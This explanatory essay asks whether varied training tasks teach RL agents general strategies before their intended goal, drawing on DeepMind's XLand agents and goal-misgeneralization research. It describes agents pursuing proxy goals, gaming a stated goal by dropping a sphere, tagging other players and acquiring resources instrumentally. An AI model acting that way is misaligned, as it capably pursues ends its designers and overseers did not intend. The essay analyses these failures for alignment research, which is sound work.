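# Do widely varied training tasks teach AI agents general strategies sooner than the intended goal?

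## What is the question, and what do its terms mean?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn it the most reward. The reward is a number that the designers' code gives the agent as it acts. For a long time, researchers mostly trained each agent on a single game or kind of maze, and the agent became good at little else. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) described agents that DeepMind, the London AI laboratory, had trained on a vast number of generated games in a simulated 3D world named XLand. In games new to them, these agents explored, experimented and used objects as simple tools.

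Exploring and trying things out are general strategies because they help in almost any game. The question is whether training on widely varied tasks teaches an agent such strategies sooner than it teaches the agent to pursue the goal its designers intended. Whether the strategies appear, whether the variety of tasks caused them, and whether the agent serves the goal it was given are separate questions, and a yes to one doesn't settle the others. For example, variety might make an agent very good at exploring while it still fetches the wrong object.

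### How an agent learns from reward

A company might train a robot in its warehouse to bring many kinds of objects to many loading docks. Each order specifies an object and a dock, and the robot gets a reward of 1 when the object arrives there. The robot's *policy* is the rule that links what it observes to what it does next. In current systems the policy is a neural network, and training adjusts its weights so that actions that led to more reward become more likely.

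More reward means more over the whole run of an order, called an episode. Samvelyan (2025), in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, gives the usual definition of the *return*, the total reward with later reward discounted:

return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.99, a delivery at step 100 is worth about 0.37 and a delivery at step 200 about 0.14. So the robot gains from anything that saves time, whatever it is carrying. If the best possible policy delivers at step 100 and the robot delivers at step 200, the robot's *regret* is the difference, about 0.23.

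The robot's *task distribution* is the set of orders and floor layouts it practises on, with the frequency of each. Agents tend to overfit, meaning they learn the quirks of the environments they practised in. To counter this, researchers use *procedural generation*, in which a program creates very many variants by laying out walls, objects and starting positions afresh. Samvelyan calls each variant a level. To find out whether the agent has learned more than its training levels, researchers test it on *held-out tasks*, which are reserved for testing and never used in training. In the strict form of the test, which *The Role of Diverse Replay for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) adopts, the agent is judged on its first attempt, with no period of adaptation.

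The robot also needs to know what the current order is. A *goal-conditioned agent* receives a description of its goal as part of its input. The XLand agents were goal-conditioned. At every step, Stooke and colleagues gave each agent its own goal along with the camera image, but did not let it observe the reward.

### Strategies, instrumental goals and the goal the designers want

A *general strategy*, also called an "instrumental heuristic", is a behaviour that raises reward under many different goals. For example, the robot might scan an aisle before driving in, push a loose pallet aside, or top up its battery whenever it passes a charger. These behaviours speed up deliveries no matter which dock today's order names. Stooke and colleagues similarly described the XLand behaviours as "generally applicable, rather than optimal for any specific task".

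An *instrumental goal* is something the agent steers toward because it helps with other goals. A robot with only a habit turns left at the end of aisle 9, where the charger stands, because turning left there has usually been rewarded. A robot with charging as an instrumental goal keeps track of its charge and of which routes end at a charger, and chooses its route accordingly. If the charger is moved, the first robot still turns left, while the second drives to the new spot.

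Researchers disagree about how much must go on inside an agent before it counts as steering. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2024) require a policy to represent outcomes that its behaviour could influence, represent predictions of which plans lead to which outcomes, and consistently use both to pick actions that it predicts will bring about some favoured outcomes. They call it an open question how far existing policies do this. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) use a weaker standard in *Goal Misgeneralization*, where behaviour is consistent with a goal if an observer can view it as performing the corresponding task well, whatever the network represents. By that standard, a robot with a wide enough range of charging habits has a charging goal. Reports that an agent "explores" or "uses tools" therefore usually establish only a general strategy,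 unless somebody has also run a test like moving the charger to see whether the robot still reaches it.

The *intended goal* is what the designers want the agent to pursue. The company wants goods to reach the right customers unbroken, with nobody hurt on the way. The *specified goal* is what the company wrote down, which is the order plus a reward of 1 when the object's tag registers at the named dock. A crushed crate with a working tag earns full reward, so the specification captures only part of the intended goal.

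A *proxy goal* calls for nearly the same behaviour as the intended goal in training but different behaviour elsewhere, so it can lead the robot astray even when the specification is sound. Suppose that in the training warehouse a lamp lights up over whichever dock the current order names. "Take it to the lit dock" then earns exactly as much as "take it to the dock on the order". More orders would not separate the two goals, however varied the objects and docks, because the lamp always marks the right dock. An evening when the lamps were faulty would be a *distinguishing level*, a training situation in which pursuing the proxy can earn less than pursuing the intended goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) defines a non-distinguishing level as one in which every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for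 the true goal. Training there gives no signal against pursuing the proxy optimally.

An instrumental goal can also become a proxy. Ngo and colleagues point out that many real tasks require an agent to acquire resources, so training could reinforce resource acquisition across all of them. They write that a wider range of tasks would break many accidental links between reward and features of the environment, but that some might survive. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes a toy case in which an agent rewarded only for opening chests kept gathering keys it had little use for.

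"Goal" also has two meanings for an agent that takes orders. Within one episode, the goal is a specific outcome, such as getting the blue crate to dock 4, while across all episodes it is a disposition to carry out whatever the order says. The robot that follows the lamps completes every training order but lacks that disposition. If the order names a different dock and the lamp stays where it was, the robot still goes to the same dock as before. A policy that behaves the same whatever goal it is given is *goal-blind*. This robot may be only partly goal-blind, since it may still read correctly which object to pick up.

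Designers want more from an agent than a disposition to follow instructions. Ngo and colleagues note that InstructGPT, an early language model that OpenAI trained to follow instructions, learned from instructions in English and then followed instructions in French, which suggests to them that it had acquired some general representation of obedience. Shah and colleagues list the same model as a probable failure because its makers intended it to be helpful, truthful and harmless, and it seems to have learned to be informative even when that does harm. The second reading is a conjecture, but the two are compatible, since an agent can follow instructions in new situations without pursuing the intended goal.

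### Four outcomes in a new building

Now the company moves the robot to another building. The new building has ramps and a different aisle layout, and a lamp over a dock there means that the dock is closed for repair. Mikulik (2019), in *2-D Robustness*, proposed treating an agent's capability and its goal as two separate axes. Each may or may not carry over to the new building, so there are four possible outcomes.

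If both the capability and the goal survive, the robot finds its way through the new aisles, climbs the ramps and delivers to the dock on the order. If only the goal survives, it heads for the right dock but gets stuck on the first ramp. If only the capability survives, it drives through the building easily but stacks the day's freight at the wrong dock, which is under repair. This is called *goal misgeneralization*. If neither survives, it heads for a lamp and gets stuck on the first ramp.

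The two stuck robots look almost alike from outside, but if both are taught to climb ramps, one becomes the robot the company wanted and the other starts filling the closed dock. Ngo and colleagues make the point more generally, using the example of a policy that plans with a learned model of the world and a learned estimate of reward. If the reward estimate is biased, a better model of the world could make matters worse, because the policy then plans more competently toward the wrong goal.

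*A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes the usual measure of generalization as the gap between performance in training and in testing. This does not help much here, because a single number cannot distinguish a robot that is stuck from one that is pursuing the wrong goal. *2-D Robustness* acknowledges that its two axes have no obvious measures either. Later authors proposed working definitions. Langosco and colleagues diagnose goal misgeneralization when the agent gets low reward in the new setting and its behavior is more probable if it is maximizing some reward than if it is a mechanism with no goal. Shah and colleagues add the condition that the agent must be capable of the intended goal in the new setting. They provisionally take this to mean that it could learn to do the task well with a little tuning, compared with learning the task from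 scratch.

That condition can decide whether a failure counts as goal misgeneralization. Suppose the new building labels its docks in a script the robot has never seen, and the robot heads briskly for the lamps. This is goal misgeneralization under Langosco and colleagues' definition, but under Shah and colleagues' it depends on whether the robot would learn the new script quickly. Identifying the goal is a capability, so an agent may fail to pursue the right goal because it can't tell what that goal is.

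### Why a capable agent with the wrong goal is worse

Langosco and colleagues argue that an agent that capably pursues an incorrect goal can bring about arbitrarily bad situations, whereas an incapable agent can only cause accidents. Shah and colleagues showed a small version of this in a simulated agent that had learned to visit coloured spheres in the correct order by following an expert. When they turned its camera image upside down, the agent got stuck. When they instead replaced the expert with a guide that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent skilfully followed the guide and was penalised repeatedly, even though it could observe the penalties. Its final score was heavily negative, whereas standing still or moving at random would usually have scored 0 or 1.

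That is one agent in one simulation, and accidents can also be serious, since a warehouse robot that tips over a loaded rack can kill someone. The ranking is more convincing as a claim about what happens as agents improve, because greater skill makes accidents rarer but lets an agent pursue the wrong goal further before anything stops it. Mikulik suggested that, for some systems, people might prefer an agent that is totally confused in a new situation to one that competently pursues the wrong goal.

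Developers widen the range of training tasks largely because they want agents that can handle new situations. If wide training teaches the general strategies before the intended goal, it produces the worst of the four robots for a while, or in some places.

### What "faster" could mean

The claim that an agent learns general strategies faster than the intended goal has three readings, and each calls for a different measurement.

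- Earlier in training. The company saves a copy of the robot, a *checkpoint*, every few hours and tests them all. The strategies are faster if they work on held-out orders at an earlier checkpoint than the one at which the robot begins to go by the dock on the order.
- With fewer distinct tasks. The company trains separate robots on 10, 100 and 1,000 kinds of order, with the same total amount of practice. The strategies are faster if a smaller variety is enough to make them work on held-out orders.
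- Further from the training tasks. The company takes one finished robot through buildings less and less like the first. The strategies are faster, in the sense that they carry further, if they still work where the order no longer governs where the objects go.

The answers can differ. Suppose a robot learns to find shortcuts in the first week of training, but that ability fails at the first ramp. Late in training it starts reading the dock numbers, and it can then do so in any building. The robot would have learned the strategies earlier, even though the goal generalized further.

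Each reading also points to a different remedy. If the robot merely learns the strategies earlier than the goal, longer training closes the gap, and the risk is stopping too soon. If the strategies take fewer tasks to learn, adding tasks closes it, as long as the lamps are off in some of the new ones. If the strategies carry over to a wider range of buildings than the goal does, both remedies may fall short. The robot may still act skillfully towards the wrong goal in buildings that differ enough from the training warehouse, and the company would have to find out how much difference is too much before it sends the robot in.

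## Which general strategies did the XLand agents learn, and did variety teach them?

In XLand, researchers at DeepMind trained an agent on an enormous range of goals and simulated worlds, then tested it in worlds it had never seen. The agent coped well, and some of its behaviour there looks like general strategy. It is harder to say whether the variety of tasks taught it those strategies, because the researchers also controlled which tasks it practised on and, for part of the training, rewarded it for something other than keeping its goal satisfied.

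### What an XLand task consists of

A task combines a world, a game and a set of co-players. The world is a walled landscape. A program builds it from tiles at up to six heights, with ramps between them, and scatters cubes, spheres, pyramids and slabs in three colours across it. Each player carries a gadget. The freeze gadget holds an object in place for five seconds. The tagging gadget removes an object or another player for three seconds, after which it reappears where it began the episode. The game assigns each player a goal. The co-players are other policies, ranging from one that never moves to agents from earlier rounds of training. An episode lasts 900 steps, or two minutes in real time.

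Stooke and colleagues built the goals from 212 elementary relations, each either true or false at any moment. A relation might be that the black cube is on the grey floor, or that the agent is near, sees or is holding something. A goal has up to three options and is met when any one of them holds. Each option has up to three conditions that must all hold at once. A condition can require a relation to be true or to be false.

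One of their examples uses four conditions:

- A: the agent is holding the purple sphere.
- B: the agent is near the yellow sphere.
- C: the agent sees its opponent.
- D: the opponent is not holding the yellow sphere.

The goal is "A and B, or else B and C and D". With 1 for true and 0 for false, the reward at each step is

reward = max( min(A, B), min(B, C, D) )

The minimum makes an option 1 only if all its conditions hold, and the maximum makes the reward 1 if at least one option is 1. Suppose the agent stands empty-handed beside the yellow sphere and the opponent walks into view. A is 0 and the other three conditions are 1, so the first option gives 0, the second gives 1, and the agent earns 1. If the opponent then grabs the yellow sphere, D drops to 0 and the reward stops, but the agent can earn it again by picking up the purple sphere and staying close to the yellow one.

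An XLand agent earns 1 at every step at which its goal holds, whereas the warehouse robot earned its reward only once, on delivery. If the agent satisfies its goal after 200 steps and keeps it satisfied for the remaining 700, it collects 700. It therefore has to reach a rewarding state quickly and then avoid spoiling it. Because it sees neither its reward nor the other players' goals, it also has to recognise that state without help, even when three cubes happen to fall into the right arrangement.

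Combining around 200 relations in this way allows more than 10¹⁸ different goals, of which the agents met a tiny fraction. *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021), DeepMind's blog post accompanying the paper, reports that the last round of training included roughly 700,000 games in 4,000 worlds, which made 3.4 million distinct tasks. Each agent in that round trained for 200 billion steps, which would take more than 800 years in real time.

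### How the researchers chose the training tasks

Most tasks drawn at random from this space are useless for training at any given moment, because the agent either fails at them completely or has already mastered them. Stooke and colleagues therefore filtered the tasks before training on them. The agent and a policy that chose its actions at random each played every candidate task ten times. The filter rejected a task as too easy if the agent scored highly, and as too hard if the agent did not reliably beat the random policy. It also rejected tasks on which the random policy did well enough. One possible setting, for example, rejects any task on which the agent scores more than 450 points in even one of its ten tries.

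The thresholds changed during training. Several agents trained side by side, each with its own thresholds. When one agent clearly outscored another on a separate set of validation tasks, a copy of the stronger agent replaced the weaker one, with small random changes to the thresholds. From time to time, the researchers also picked the best agent and started a new generation of networks from scratch. The new networks learned partly by imitating that agent for their first 4 billion steps. From the third of the five generations onwards, the filter passed tasks with stronger co-players, more direct competition and fewer options to choose from.

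The researchers then tested the final agent on 11,746 generated tasks whose games and worlds had never occurred in training. It earned reward on at least one of 900 steps in every task that a human could have solved. It did the same in 36 of the researchers' 42 hand-designed tasks, which included versions of hide and seek and capture the flag. This standard is easy to meet, but a brittle agent would often have failed it.

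### What the agent did in unfamiliar tasks

The most striking behaviour is probably an agent improvising a ramp. Stooke and colleagues told the agent to get near a purple pyramid on an upper floor that had no ramp leading up to it. The world generator never produces such a layout, so the agent could not have met one in training. At first it moved around the raised block. Then it began throwing objects, and after about five seconds a slab landed partly on the upper floor. The agent froze the slab in place, walked up it and reached the pyramid.

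No XLand goal mentions a slab, so moving one is never the point of a game. Either the agent had learned that slabs are useful for something else, or it throws whatever is at hand. The researchers leave both possibilities open. The agent may have been searching for a ramp hidden under the objects, or it may have had a habit of throwing things around when nothing else works. If it was a habit, the agent found the ramp by luck, and its skill was in freezing the slab and climbing it.

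The paper illustrates this with a single episode. DeepMind also published clips in which the agents use objects to reach the same pyramid in several different ways, so it happened more than once, but neither publication gives the number of attempts. In the paper's appendix, Stooke and colleagues list a task in which the agent must use objects to reach a target on a higher floor, and they report that the agent never scored in it. This sounds very much like the task in the clips, and they don't explain why the results differ. The agent scored in only one of the three hand-made tasks with "tool use" in their names.

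A second illustrated episode shows the agent experimenting. It had to place a black cube and a yellow cube near a purple one while keeping black and yellow apart, which meant forming a line with purple in the middle. The agent began by pushing all three together. After about ten seconds, with black and yellow too close to each other, it turned its camera on the cubes and started to rearrange them. It kept rearranging them and looking at them until they were in a correct arrangement at around 50 seconds. It then looked at them again and left them alone.

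The stopping is better evidence than the shuffling, because an agent that only shuffled things around would have kept going and lost the reward. But the agent's estimate of future reward still seemed unsettled when it stopped, and one episode can't show whether it recognised the solution or stopped by chance. The researchers' analysis of the network's internal activity does suggest that it registers rewarding states. They suggest the behaviour may be a fallback for when the agent cannot solve a task directly.

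In another episode, the agent was on its way to put a black pyramid on an orange floor when a yellow sphere came into view. It placed the pyramid near the sphere instead, which was another of its options. The researchers had built part of this apparently flexible planning into the network. A module estimates the value of each option separately, alongside the value of the whole goal, and shifts the network's internal state toward an option with a higher estimated value. The switch is therefore partly due to the module's design, whatever the variety of tasks contributed.

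The researchers describe two further behaviours in the paper's introduction. The agent seeks out other players to find out what they are doing, whatever its own goal is. It also tags any player holding an object that matters to its goal, whatever that player intends. These behaviours would be important if they are as general as the description suggests, because the second amounts to removing anyone who might be in the way, including a player who was about to help. But the researchers give no counts for either. The agent did score in hand-made tasks that call for tagging, but the goal rewards tagging in those tasks, so the scores don't show whether the agent tags players when it doesn't need to.

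### The behaviours that the researchers counted

Stooke and colleagues measured some behaviours between players. They saved 13 checkpoints of a final-generation agent, one every 10 billion steps, and paired each with itself and every other, for 169 pairings. They had never trained these checkpoints against one another.

Later checkpoints were better at both hiding and seeking in hide and seek, although the game was never part of the training. The researchers suppose that the skill came from other games, some of which rewarded a player for seeing its opponent. They also built a version of Chicken, in which both players lose out if both try to dominate. Later checkpoints cooperated more with copies of themselves and dominated more against an early checkpoint.

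The conflict-avoidance test bears most directly on general strategies. One player could score by putting either a purple or a yellow sphere on an orange floor, while the other could score only by putting the yellow sphere on a grey floor. Both spheres were equally far away, so the only apparent reason for the first player to prefer purple was to stay out of the other's way. As training went on, the agent chose the purple sphere more and more often when it played against a copy of itself, but its return did not rise to match. Early checkpoints kept competing for the yellow sphere and earned less and less as their opponents became more advanced.

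If avoiding conflict brought the agent little extra reward in this game, it presumably learned to do so in other games, as one would expect of a general strategy. The researchers conclude the same, and they attribute the change purely to the shifting mix of training tasks.

The evidence is weaker than it first appears. In the main text, the researchers describe testing each pairing on 1,000 different worlds, but in the appendix they write that they ran the conflict game in a single world, with 1,000 episodes per pairing. With one layout and fixed colours, a growing preference for purple spheres, or for the side where the purple sphere lay, could produce a very similar curve. They don't mention a run with the colours swapped. The large number of episodes makes it fairly certain that the agent's choices changed, but does little to show why they changed.

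### Where the strategies failed

One kind of hand-made task requires the agent to reach its target by bridging a chasm with objects. Stooke and colleagues report that their agents fell in and stayed there, although the appendix lists some reward for the agent on the narrower of two gaps. The generator never makes a region that a player cannot escape, so during training the agent lost a little time at worst when it dropped off a ledge to look around. It kept behaving as though it could not be trapped.

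This resembles the lamps in the training warehouse. Trial and error works only where the agent can undo its errors, and because it could do so in all of the thousands of different worlds it practised in, their variety did not correct the habit. This limit also helps to explain why the agent could do something new at the raised block but not at the chasm, even though neither situation existed in training. After a bad throw at the block, the agent had lost only a second or two and could throw again. At the chasm, its first mistake ended its chances for the rest of the episode.

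The agent also failed when a target was several floors up and it needed to build more than one ramp. An agent that finds ramps by throwing objects around would probably fail here, because it would have to get lucky twice and keep the first ramp intact in the meantime. If it understood that ramps are a means of climbing, it should have found the second one easier. The failure is therefore some evidence that the agent found its earlier ramp by chance, though building two ramps may simply take more skill or time than it had.

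The agent did not experiment with other players either. In one task, the co-player followed the agent, and the agent earned reward when the co-player stood on a certain floor. The agent could not see the co-player's goal, so it had to move around and watch how the co-player responded. It never did this. After 100 million further steps of practice on the task, about 30 minutes of training, it learned to lead the co-player to the right floor. The network was evidently capable of the behaviour, but the strategy of experimenting had not carried over to this task. Saying that the agent learned to experiment is therefore too broad, because it shuffles cubes until they fit but doesn't test how another player reacts.

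### Did the variety of tasks cause the strategies?

The obvious explanation is that 700,000 games taught the agent whatever tends to work in games. But in the first two generations, Stooke and colleagues did not reward the agent for keeping its goal satisfied. They used a scheme called *self reward-play*, in which the agent earns a point whenever its goal changes from unsatisfied to satisfied or back again:

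self reward-play reward = | rₜ − rₜ₋₁ |

Here rₜ is the ordinary reward at step t, and rₜ₋₁ is the reward one step earlier. Suppose the goal is to have the purple sphere near the yellow cube. An agent that brings the two together early on and then stands still collects hundreds of points under ordinary reward, but only one under self reward-play. To get more, it must take the sphere away, bring it back, and keep repeating this until the episode ends. Self reward-play therefore rewards the agent for manipulating objects and finding out what changes the goal's status.

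The researchers introduced the scheme because ordinary reward discouraged this kind of behaviour. An agent that cannot see its reward takes a risk whenever it moves something, since the move might change the reward from 1 to 0. The researchers report that ordinary reward tended to make agents leave things alone, even across an enormous range of tasks, and that they had to reward interaction separately. This counts against the idea that variety by itself teaches experimentation.

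In later generations, a new network imitated the best agent of the previous generation, but only at steps where the step before had brought no reward. It therefore copied mainly how that agent searched for a rewarding state, and much less what the agent did after finding one.

The variety of tasks may still have preserved, and perhaps refined, strategies that self reward-play had started. From the third generation on, the agents trained on ordinary reward, and the final generation did so for well over 100 billion steps. If throwing objects around had reduced reward, that much training would probably have weakened the habit. The difference between preserving or refining strategies and teaching them matters for predicting what another varied training programme will produce.

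Stooke and colleagues also ran ablations, removing parts of the method to see how much each contributed. In one set, they trained agents from scratch and measured participation, the share of test tasks on which an agent scores at all. The full method reached 84% after 16 billion steps. Participation fell significantly as they removed the task filter, self reward-play's discounting rule, and then self reward-play itself, one after another. With all three removed, the agent learned no meaningful policy.

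Another set of ablations started from conditions like those of the third generation and ran for 20 billion steps. The measure was an agent's 10th-percentile score, which it matches or beats on about nine tasks in ten. Replacing the evolving population with eight agents on fixed settings lowered the best agent's score by about 20%. Also replacing the module that evaluates options lowered it by roughly another 30%. Removing only the task filter lowered it by about 65%.

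None of these experiments narrowed the range of tasks, so they can't show whether variety was necessary. Removing the filter, if anything, widens the range, because the agent then also practises on tasks that the filter would have thrown out. Agents trained on this wider range did much worse, so variety was not sufficient in XLand. The experiments also measured scores, not strategies. An agent with a 65% lower score might still shuffle cubes and throw slabs just as often, and the researchers don't report whether it does.

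The appendices contain no run that varies only the number of games either. They do describe an agent trained on a single goal, being near a yellow cube, in worlds that became harder as it improved. The researchers used it to generate worlds for the main experiment. Some of the co-players in the test tasks also had narrower training, such as only on goals with a single condition, but they came from earlier phases of the project and probably differed from the final agent in other ways too. The researchers don't report testing any of these agents in a room with a pyramid out of reach and no ramp. If the yellow-cube agent also threw slabs around there, the 700,000 games would look much less important.

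Another comparison shows that the XLand agent's earlier training helped, but it doesn't separate the effect of varied practice from that of a huge amount of practice. When the researchers trained a new agent on one hand-made task for 100 million steps, it usually never scored, whereas the XLand agent improved a great deal with the same amount of extra practice. The XLand agent had already trained for 200 billion steps, 2,000 times as many.

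### What "reliably produced" can mean here

Whether broad training reliably produces general strategies depends on which result we expect to repeat. People who cite XLand sometimes want to conclude that it does.

The evidence about how a single trained agent behaves is informal. DeepMind cautions that the agents' behaviour often looks accidental, but adds that it occurs consistently. This report deserves some weight because it comes from people who watched many episodes, but it doesn't include a success rate for ramp-building or the cube puzzle.

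If learning general strategies means succeeding across tasks, the evidence is good. An agent that scores in every solvable task of a large held-out set must have learned something that carries over. But we can't tell from the scores what it learned. Finding objects, recognising them and carrying them to the right place might be enough for most of the generated tasks, without tool use or experimentation.

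The evidence is weakest on whether separate training runs produce the same strategies. Each of the five generations began by imitating the one before, and within a generation better agents replaced weaker ones, so the generations were not independent attempts. The 13 checkpoints also all come from one agent at different stages of training. The ablations did start from scratch, and the full method again produced agents that scored on a wide range of tasks, so the general competence does not seem to have been a fluke. Stooke and colleagues do not report whether those agents also improvised ramps or avoided conflicts.

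"Reliably" therefore applies at most to one training recipe, which combined varied tasks with a filter that kept them at the right difficulty and an early phase that rewarded agents for changing things. A company that borrowed only the variety, and trained its robot from scratch on random orders with ordinary reward, should not expect the same strategies to appear, because the XLand agent trained that way learned almost nothing.

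## Did the XLand agents also learn to pursue the goal they were given?

The agents largely did learn to pursue the goal they were given. When Stooke and colleagues changed an agent's goal partway through an episode, it pursued the new one. Its internal activity also reflected whether the goal was met, even though the agent never saw its reward. But the researchers had built some of this into the network, and their tests don't show whether the agent would do what its designers wanted when the stated goal left part of it out.

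### Meeting a goal and keeping it met

The final agent scored in every held-out test task that a human could solve, but a single step of reward counted as scoring. One hand-made task rewards the agent for staying where it starts. The researchers list it among the tasks in which the agent scored, but presumably any agent gets some reward there before it moves away.

An agent can do well on this measure without learning to keep its goal met. Self reward-play rewards an agent for switching its goal between met and unmet, so it taught the earlier agents to undo the goal soon after reaching it. After two generations of this training, the best agent already scored in 91% of the test tasks. The final agent scored in 95%, and the rest were impossible.

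The researchers divided each agent's score on a task by an estimate of the best obtainable score, which they took from the strongest mix of agents they had trained. At the 10th percentile of test tasks, the self reward-play agent scored 23% and the final agent scored 82%. The final agent's median score was 112%, which is higher than the estimated best. It could hardly have scored this well without keeping its goals met for long stretches.

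The XLand agents learned to search and to handle objects before they learned to keep a goal satisfied. However, the researchers imposed that order by starting with self reward-play. Once they switched to ordinary reward, the third generation quickly overtook the second. Agents that could already find a rewarding state seem to have had little trouble learning to stay in it.

### Changing the goal partway through an episode

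During training, an agent's goal never changed within an episode. To test whether the agent could cope with a change, Stooke and colleagues used 500 test tasks whose goals had only one condition each, such as being near the yellow sphere. The co-players stood still. Each episode lasted 1,350 steps, 50% longer than usual. The agent had one goal for the first 450 steps, and the researchers ignored its score. They then gave it a different goal and counted the reward over the remaining 900 steps.

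For comparison, the researchers ran the same agent in the same games but wiped its memory when the goal changed, as if a new episode had begun. The agent scored almost exactly the same with and without the wipe. If remembering the old goal had kept the agent returning to the old target, it should have scored worse with its memory intact.

This makes it very unlikely that the agent ignored its goal, though the test doesn't show how much of the score depended on reading the goal. The researchers plot the score of a policy that acts at random, but a policy that roams around and picks things up would probably beat random actions whatever its goal was. A better baseline would be the trained agent itself, scored on the new goal while its input still showed the old one.

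The tie is also slightly disappointing, because the agent with its memory intact had already spent 450 steps in the room, half a normal episode. An agent that planned its route from a remembered map should have reached the new target sooner than one with a blank memory. The agent may have remembered little of the room, or the games may have been too easy for the head start to matter. Traces of the old goal may also have slowed it by about as much as the map helped.

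### How the goal enters the network

The agent's network contains a goal-attention module, which affects how we should interpret this result. The camera image passes through image-processing layers into a recurrent memory, which keeps a running summary of what the agent has seen. This memory never receives the goal. A separate small network turns the goal into a list of 256 numbers, which the module uses to pick out the parts of the summary that matter for the goal. The agent's next action depends on what the module picks out. The module also does this for each of the goal's options, producing separate value estimates that help the agent switch between options.

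Stooke and colleagues put the module after the memory so that the network could estimate what would happen under a different goal without replaying the whole episode. They write that this placement is arguably also why the agent reacts so easily to a new goal. The old goal can affect the memory only through what the agent saw and did while pursuing it. The result of the switching test therefore partly reflects how the researchers designed the network.

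But the module didn't guarantee that the agent would use its goal. Training could have adjusted the module until its output hardly depended on the goal, and presumably would have if ignoring the goal had earned more reward. In the ablations, the agent scored about 30% lower without the module. The researchers don't report running the switching test on that version, so we don't know whether it followed its goals less faithfully or was just less skilful.

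The agent also had help in learning what its goals meant. At every training step, the network had to predict which of the goal's conditions were true, and an extra loss penalised it when its predictions differed from the correct answers supplied by the simulator. The agent therefore learned what "near the yellow sphere" looks like from direct correction as well as from reward. A company could do the same for a robot told to put a crate on dock 4. This would be much harder for "nobody is in danger", because no program can reliably supply the right answer.

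### Signs of the goal inside the network

The researchers also looked for the goal in the network's internal activity. They recorded that activity at 180,000 moments in the test tasks, and an algorithm sorted the recordings into 900 clusters by similarity, without any information about what was happening in the game. For each cluster, the researchers then worked out how often the goal had been met at those moments, and used this to guess whether it was met at any given moment. They graded the guesses by balanced accuracy:

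balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of "yes" moments guessed correctly + share of "no" moments guessed correctly)

Always answering "no" gives a balanced accuracy of 0.5, however rarely the goal is met. The researchers treated a property as present in the network if the balanced accuracy was at least 0.8.

Information about whether the goal was met passed this test, so the network must have worked it out from the camera image and the stated goal. During training, though, the researchers fed the latest reward to a second value estimate used only for learning, and another loss pulled the network's own estimate toward that one. The agent had no such help during evaluation.

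A signal that accompanies success doesn't necessarily guide the agent. An agent standing next to its target sees different things from one that is still searching, and the clusters may partly reflect that difference. To test whether the signal affects behavior, someone would have to switch it on artificially and see whether the agent stops searching, which Stooke and colleagues don't report doing.

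The XLand researchers failed to find information about the conditions of options that the agent wasn't pursuing, and concluded that it has a "very good, but focused, understanding" of the world. This conclusion may be too strong, because they searched for a sign that the network's predictions were correct for every condition in the goal. A network could have decent guesses about six conditions without any sign of whether all six are right. The agent evidently does have some information about other options, because in the episode where it turned aside to put its pyramid near a yellow sphere, its value estimate for that option jumped as soon as the sphere came into view, while it was still pursuing another.

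The value estimates provide one more check. A goal with two options can't be worth less than either option alone, because an agent can always ignore one of them. On goals with two or three options, the agent's estimates followed this rule about 90% of the time. But the researchers had trained the network to follow it, so the figure mostly measures how well that training worked. They report how often the estimates broke the rule but not by how much, so the errors in the other 10% could be trivial or serious.

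### Why none of this tests the intended goal

XLand computes the reward exactly from the stated goal, so an agent that achieves that goal always earns the reward it should, in training and in every test. These results therefore can't show what the agent would do if the designers wanted something that the stated goal left out.

The agent also had no easy substitute for the goal statement. The researchers combined worlds and games at random before filtering them, so nothing in a world reliably indicated the goal. In the warehouse example, there were no lamps over the docks, and the robot read its orders because it had nothing else to go by. Researchers have tested other agents with a misleading cue that conflicted with the goal, but Stooke and colleagues did not run such a test.

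In one hand-made task, an agent satisfied the stated goal without achieving its purpose. The agent was supposed to stop a purple sphere from rolling to the bottom of a slope. The stated goal was that the sphere must not touch the bottom floor and the agent must not be holding it. The fourth-generation agent lifted the sphere and dropped it, earning reward for the brief moments when it was falling. The fifth-generation agent threw the sphere up the slope and blocked it with its body, and it often managed to pin the sphere against a wall for the rest of the episode.

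The later agent did what the designers intended, but doing so also earned it more reward. Its improvement is therefore evidence of greater skill, but doesn't show that the agent had come any closer to caring about the purpose of the task.

### Steering by the goal, or choosing a routine

Two explanations could account for all these results. The agent may be pursuing the goal itself, with a network that represents the outcome described in the goal statement and predicts where different actions lead, so that the agent can act accordingly. Or the agent may have learned a set of routines, and the statement selects one of them. For example, "Near the yellow sphere" might select the routine of roaming until something round and yellow appears, walking up to it and stopping.

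The agent can't have stored a routine for every complete game, because the researchers kept the test games out of training, even in versions with the colours swapped. But it could have stored one for each condition, since there are only 212, or 424 counting their negations. The switching test used goals with exactly one condition. The researchers held out whole games, meaning the goals of all the players together, so the agent had probably practised many of those single conditions in training games where its co-players had different goals. We should therefore expect success in the switching test just as much if the agent used stored routines as if it used steering.

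The readings predict different behavior when no routine fits. An agent that steers by its goal should look for a new means to the stated outcome, and should drop a familiar one if it can foresee a different result. An agent with a store of routines should try one after another and succeed if one happens to work. The cube puzzle looks more like the second case, because the agent shuffled the cubes for most of a minute before it hit on a correct arrangement. The agent's fall into the chasm also fits the second case, since it was heading for an object it could never reach from inside the chasm. But an agent that steered by its goal would also have fallen in if it misunderstood chasms.

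A routine like "move things around until the goal is met" already contains much of the goal, because an agent needs some representation of the outcome to know when to stop. It doesn't need to foresee what its next move will do, and an agent without that foresight could account for almost everything the researchers observed. Such an agent meets Shah and colleagues' weaker standard for having the goal it was given. Ngo and colleagues also require the policy to predict which plans lead to which outcomes, and the XLand analyses didn't look for such predictions. The value estimates predict how much reward is coming, not which outcome a plan will lead to.

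The training method was model-free, meaning that it never explicitly taught the network to predict what an action would do to the world. Such training may not favour the routines over planning. Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026) report in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* that agents trained this way to forage in generated arenas developed implicit planning. The researchers could detect it only with analysis tools borrowed from neuroscience, so it may be hard to tell from an agent's reward whether it plans.

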